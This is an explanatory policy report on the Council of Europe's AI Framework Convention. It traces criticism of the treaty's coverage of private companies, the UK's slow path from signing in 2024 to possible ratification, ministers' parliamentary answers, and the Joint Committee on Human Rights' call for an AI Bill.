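The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, whose members come from national parliaments, approved the draft unanimously on 18 April 2024, according to Agence Europe's *Parliamentary Assembly of Council of Europe votes in favour*. But it regretted that the text "does not cover to an equal extent public and private actors", as quoted in CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*. The Assembly had always wanted the treaty to cover private actors. It called on member states to apply the treaty to them in full, according to Digital Watch's *Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe calls for comprehensive application*. Norway has undertaken to do so.

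The Assembly can fairly say that Chapters II to VI contain a loophole for companies, but the treaty does not exempt companies entirely. Hoxtell overstates the gap in writing that the treaty "excludes private-sector and national-security applications", because every party must address the risks from companies and report on what it has done. This duty is weak, however, because almost any measure might satisfy it and no outside body can give a binding ruling that a party has breached it.

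Civil society groups warned during the talks that a treaty without enforceable rights could become a mere declaration of principles, Hoxtell reports. The drafts support their complaint that negotiators weakened the text. Stoyanova found that early versions gave people specific rights, such as access to records and human review, which were removed by July 2023. The first draft also provided for national supervisory authorities and a procedure that could lead to a ban on a system. The adopted text has "oversight mechanisms" and no such procedure. Hoxtell does credit the groups with securing the impact assessments in Article 16 and the human rights condition on the national security exemption.

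Stoyanova doubts that abstract duties are necessarily weaker. The EU's AI Act has special rules for "high-risk" systems, and a system can escape that label if, for example, it performs only a narrow procedural task. The treaty has no such categories, so its general duties apply to every system in scope. This is a good argument that the duties apply broadly, but a weaker argument that they are strong, because each state has so much freedom to decide what they mean. The articles on remedies and safeguards also have their own thresholds.

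The main defence of the text is that its flexibility was deliberate. According to Stoyanova, the preparatory committee argued that detailed rules would be premature and might obstruct innovation. Hoxtell adds that broad principles can outlast particular technologies, as those in the Council of Europe's cybercrime convention have, but expects states to apply them unevenly. Wide membership has become a weaker argument for the text since the signing because, in Hoxtell's view, the US is highly unlikely to ratify under the Trump administration.

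The Conference of the Parties could make up for some of the treaty's vagueness. It will determine the format of states' reports, and detailed reports would make it easier to hold governments to their commitments, although Hoxtell warns that heavy scrutiny could deter states that have not yet ratified. The Conference also has twelve months from the treaty's entry into force to adopt its rules of procedure by consensus. The UK will have a say in those rules only if it is a party when they are adopted.

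## What has the UK done since it signed?

By October 2026, two years after signing the Framework Convention, the UK had not ratified it, and ministers had given no date for doing so. They still promised to implement the treaty, but now talked mainly about using existing UK law. No other Council of Europe member state had ratified it either, so the treaty was not yet in force.

### The signing

Shabana Mahmood, the Lord Chancellor and justice secretary, signed the treaty in Vilnius on 5 September 2024, two months after Labour came to power. Officials had negotiated it entirely under Conservative governments. The Committee of Ministers had adopted the text in May, so the new ministers could decide whether to sign it but could not change it.

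In its press release on the signing, *UK signs first international treaty addressing risks of artificial intelligence* (2024), the UK government claimed "a key role" in the negotiations but gave no examples. The UK had a seat on the Committee's Bureau and, by the end, a large delegation. But a government that had worked to keep companies out of the treaty could make the same claim, so it is not evidence of what the UK argued for.

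The press release also made the treaty sound stricter than it is. It said that countries would manage AI "within strict parameters", but each state chooses most of its own methods. It also said that "existing laws and measures will be enhanced" once the UK had ratified the treaty and brought it into effect.

The Law Gazette reported that the Ministry of Justice gave one example of an enhanced law, saying that aspects of the Online Safety Act, which regulates online platforms, would better tackle the risk of AI using biased data and producing unfair outcomes. The press release on the government's website does not include this example. The example is slightly puzzling because ratification alone would not change the Act. Parliament would have to amend it, or Ofcom, which enforces it, would have to apply it differently.

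### What ministers have told Parliament

In October 2024, Lord Vallance gave peers the first account of the next steps. He agreed that the UK could carry out the treaty without "new red tape". Earl Russell, a Liberal Democrat, asked whether the government would implement it through the AI Bill that Labour had promised. According to Parallel Parliament, Vallance replied that ministers would bring the treaty forward "in the usual way", that this would "not happen overnight", and that the AI Bill was "a different proposition".

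Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer who advises the law firm DLA Piper on AI policy, has been the most persistent questioner since then. In March 2025 he asked the government for a full implementation plan (Hansard, *European Convention on Human Rights*, 2025). He asked how UK law would change, what extra powers and money regulators would get, and how the effects of AI on vulnerable groups would be monitored. He also noted that the Ministry of Justice had since repeated the promise of enhanced laws in a report to Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights.

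On 3 February 2026 he asked when the UK would ratify the treaty. Lord Leong, answering for the government, listed the international bodies the UK works with, including the Council of Europe, but did not mention the treaty, according to Hansard's *AI Superintelligence Debate* (2026).

Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, was more forthcoming three weeks later, when he gave evidence to the Joint Committee on Human Rights. Sir Desmond Swayne, a Conservative MP, asked him what stood in the way of ratification. Narayan said he saw "no significant obstacles", because the treaty largely rests on human rights protections that countries already have. He attributed the delay to the amount of work involved, which he called "pretty extensive". His answers are in the uncorrected transcript, *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026).

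In a written answer on 9 March, technology minister Baroness Lloyd of Effra promised to implement the treaty in a "proportionate, innovation-friendly way". The government would use the existing human rights framework and "sector-led regulation", the approach of the 2023 white paper, according to the UK Parliament's *Digital Technology* (2026). When Clement-Jones raised the matter again on 23 June, Lloyd told him that the treaty was "flexible" and gave states "broad discretion" over how to implement it, including through sector-led regulation, according to Westminster Brief.

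None of these five ministerial answers contains a ratification date. In fairness, only two of the questions, both from Clement-Jones, asked for one.

### Are "enhanced" laws consistent with relying on existing law?

The UK could keep most of its law, as the treaty allows, and strengthen the parts that fall short. But a government planning to do that should be able to name those parts. In June 2026 Clement-Jones quoted the promise of enhanced laws to Lloyd, who neither repeated nor withdrew it.

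The difference may partly reflect which department was speaking. The Ministry of Justice wrote of enhancing laws, while technology ministers have tended to speak of enhancing protection. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said in the signing-day press release that the treaty would "further enhance protections for human rights", and Vallance told peers much the same. Protection could improve without any change in the law, for example if regulators gave AI more attention. The choice of words may not be significant, but ministers responsible for AI have used the weaker version in Parliament.

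Relying on existing law raises a more practical difficulty, because the government first has to know where that law falls short. When Narayan gave evidence, Chi Onwurah, a Labour MP, reminded him that a Commons committee had asked in 2023 for an analysis of the gaps in AI regulation. Narayan said he had not seen a single review of that kind. The government looked for gaps one type of harm at a time, and he could not say whether regulators outside his department had done so at all.

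Lord Murray of Blidworth, a Conservative peer, asked whether people harmed by AI could already get the redress that the treaty requires. Narayan pointed to the civil courts, the Information Commissioner, Ofcom and employment law. Together, these would probably cover much of the treaty's chapter on remedies. He was less sure that these bodies could cope if AI caused harm on a large scale, and called their capacity "an ongoing area of concern".

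The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 removed most of the old limits on when an organisation may leave a decision about someone entirely to a machine. Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, called this deregulation. Narayan answered that people keep the right to be told about such a decision, to contest it and to have a human intervene. Those rights are close to the treaty's safeguards, so the Act may well be compatible with the treaty, but it is hard to describe the change as an enhancement.

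The government was also seeking powers, through the Crime and Policing Bill, to bring more AI chatbots under the Online Safety Act. Narayan presented this as a response to a gap in online safety and did not connect it with ratification.

### The steps that remain

Under the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010, a minister must lay the treaty before Parliament with an explanatory memorandum. The government can then ratify it after 21 sitting days unless either House votes against. If only the Lords object, ministers can still ratify once they have explained why. If the Commons objects, ministers can give their reasons and wait another 21 sitting days, but MPs can vote against it again, in principle indefinitely.

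The Act does not require a debate or a vote, and Parliament cannot amend the treaty. Vallance spoke of "wide consultation and consideration in Committee", which is more than the law guarantees.

UK governments normally make any necessary changes to domestic law before they ratify a treaty, because otherwise the UK could be in breach as soon as the treaty binds it. Most of the uncertainty about timing is over whether such changes are needed. If ministers decide that existing law is enough, the parliamentary stage could take a couple of months, but if they decide that a new statute is needed, ratification could easily take another year or more. Some of the work may also fall to the devolved legislatures. Policing is devolved in Scotland and Northern Ireland, for instance, so new rules on police use of AI there could be theirs to make. The government said at the signing that it would work with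 the devolved administrations, regulators and local authorities.

The UK must also make its Article 3 declaration on private companies by the time it ratifies. Swayne asked Narayan how the government would meet a duty that, as he understood it, extended to regulating the whole private sector. Narayan said that officials were still working out how to fit the treaty to the UK's sector-by-sector approach, and that any such expansion was "still an open question". Swayne had overstated the duty, but Narayan's answer could also mislead, because the UK could not ignore the risks from companies once it was bound by the treaty. Almost 18 months after signing, the government had still not settled how the treaty would apply to private companies, the question that had divided the negotiators.

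Finally, the UK would deposit an instrument of ratification, the formal document recording its consent, with the Secretary General of the Council of Europe. At the same time, it could specify whether the treaty covers territories such as Gibraltar or Jersey.

### How close the treaty is to entering into force

The treaty needs five ratifications, including at least three by Council of Europe member states, and enters into force about three months after the fifth. In late October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU on 15 May.

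The EU ratified the convention during a meeting of the Committee of Ministers in Chișinău, Moldova, according to CADE's *European Union ratifies Council of Europe AI convention*. CADE adds that the EU is now a party "alongside individual member states", but the database lists no separate signature by any EU member state.

The EU's ratification counts towards the five the treaty needs, but not towards the three that must come from member states, because the EU is not a member state of the Council of Europe. On the October figures, the treaty therefore needed four more ratifications, including three by member states. Fifteen of the signatories are member states, and the UK is the largest of them. If the UK had ratified that month, the treaty would still have needed three more ratifications.

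The UK has been slow to ratify, but no slower than the other member states that signed. In *Innovation thrives when rights come first* (2025), its submission to the Joint Committee's inquiry, ECNL urged the government to speed up ratification. Mario Hernández Ramos, who now chairs the Committee on AI, spoke at the UK Parliament in December 2025 about what parliamentarians can do to promote ratification, according to the Council of Europe's *CAI Chair Participates in Parliamentary Conference on Artificial Intelligence in London*.

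### The Joint Committee's report

The Joint Committee on Human Rights published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) on 14 September 2026, after an inquiry of more than a year. The Committee, made up of six MPs and six peers, called for an AI Bill and a new regulator. It wants the bill to give full effect to the Framework Convention, according to *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026), an article in the trade publication PPC Land. In 2024, Vallance had treated an AI bill and the Convention as separate matters.

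The treaty seems to have been a secondary part of the Committee's case. Neither the report's summary nor the press release, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), mentions it. On international agreements, the press release recommends only that the UK seek to join those on AI safety.

The Committee's findings matter for the treaty because they challenge the government's reliance on existing law. The Committee found the law on AI "patchy and confused", with gaps that would leave some people harmed by AI unable to get redress. If the Committee is right, the UK would have trouble meeting the treaty's duties on remedies without some change. The government could reply that those duties apply only above certain thresholds and leave it wide discretion.

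It could also reply, correctly, that the Committee is asking for much more than the treaty does.

| Subject | What the treaty requires | What the Committee wants in a bill |
|---|---|---|
| Bans | Assess whether any use of AI needs one | Ban some uses, such as subliminal techniques, and very powerful systems that risk widespread, very serious harm |
| Approval before use | Nothing specific | Prior approval for systems with a high risk of harming human rights |
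| Private companies | Address the risks, by means the state chooses | Due diligence duties throughout the supply chain for high-risk systems |
| Telling people about AI | Seek to ensure that they know when they are dealing with a machine | A duty to disclose and explain any use of AI that could affect people significantly |
| Oversight | At least one independent mechanism, which could be an existing regulator | A single statutory AI regulator with power to impose sanctions |

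The UK could therefore ratify without most of what the Committee proposes. The bill that ministers had in mind in 2024 was far narrower and would have done little to implement the treaty. In the King's Speech that July, the government said it would seek legislation on developers of the most powerful AI models. That would not have covered a council's benefits software or a supermarket's recruitment system. Hogan Lovells, in *UK signs first treaty on AI and human rights*, expected a bill before the end of that year. Rijo reports that none had appeared by October 2026.

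The government had two months to answer the Committee. Privacy International, in *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*, wrote that the deadline had passed "with no commitments". Ministers may not have replied, or they may have replied without promising anything. Privacy International has joined others in writing to the Prime Minister and Narayan to complain. Narayan kept the AI brief when a new Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, took office in the summer, and he now attends Cabinet. The Committee saw his staying in the role as a hopeful sign.

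On 30 November 2026, Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI, which the UK will pursue during its G20 presidency in 2027. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, November 2026), it would cover human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. These subjects overlap with the treaty's, but it is unclear whether the proposal refers to the treaty or would build on it. A G20 agreement would not complete any of the steps towards ratifying the treaty.

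Burnham also indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, according to *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, December 2026). If the government follows that order, the Joint Committee's route to implementing the treaty will probably have to wait. Ministers could still ratify sooner, but they would first need to be satisfied that the UK can meet its obligations without the bill.
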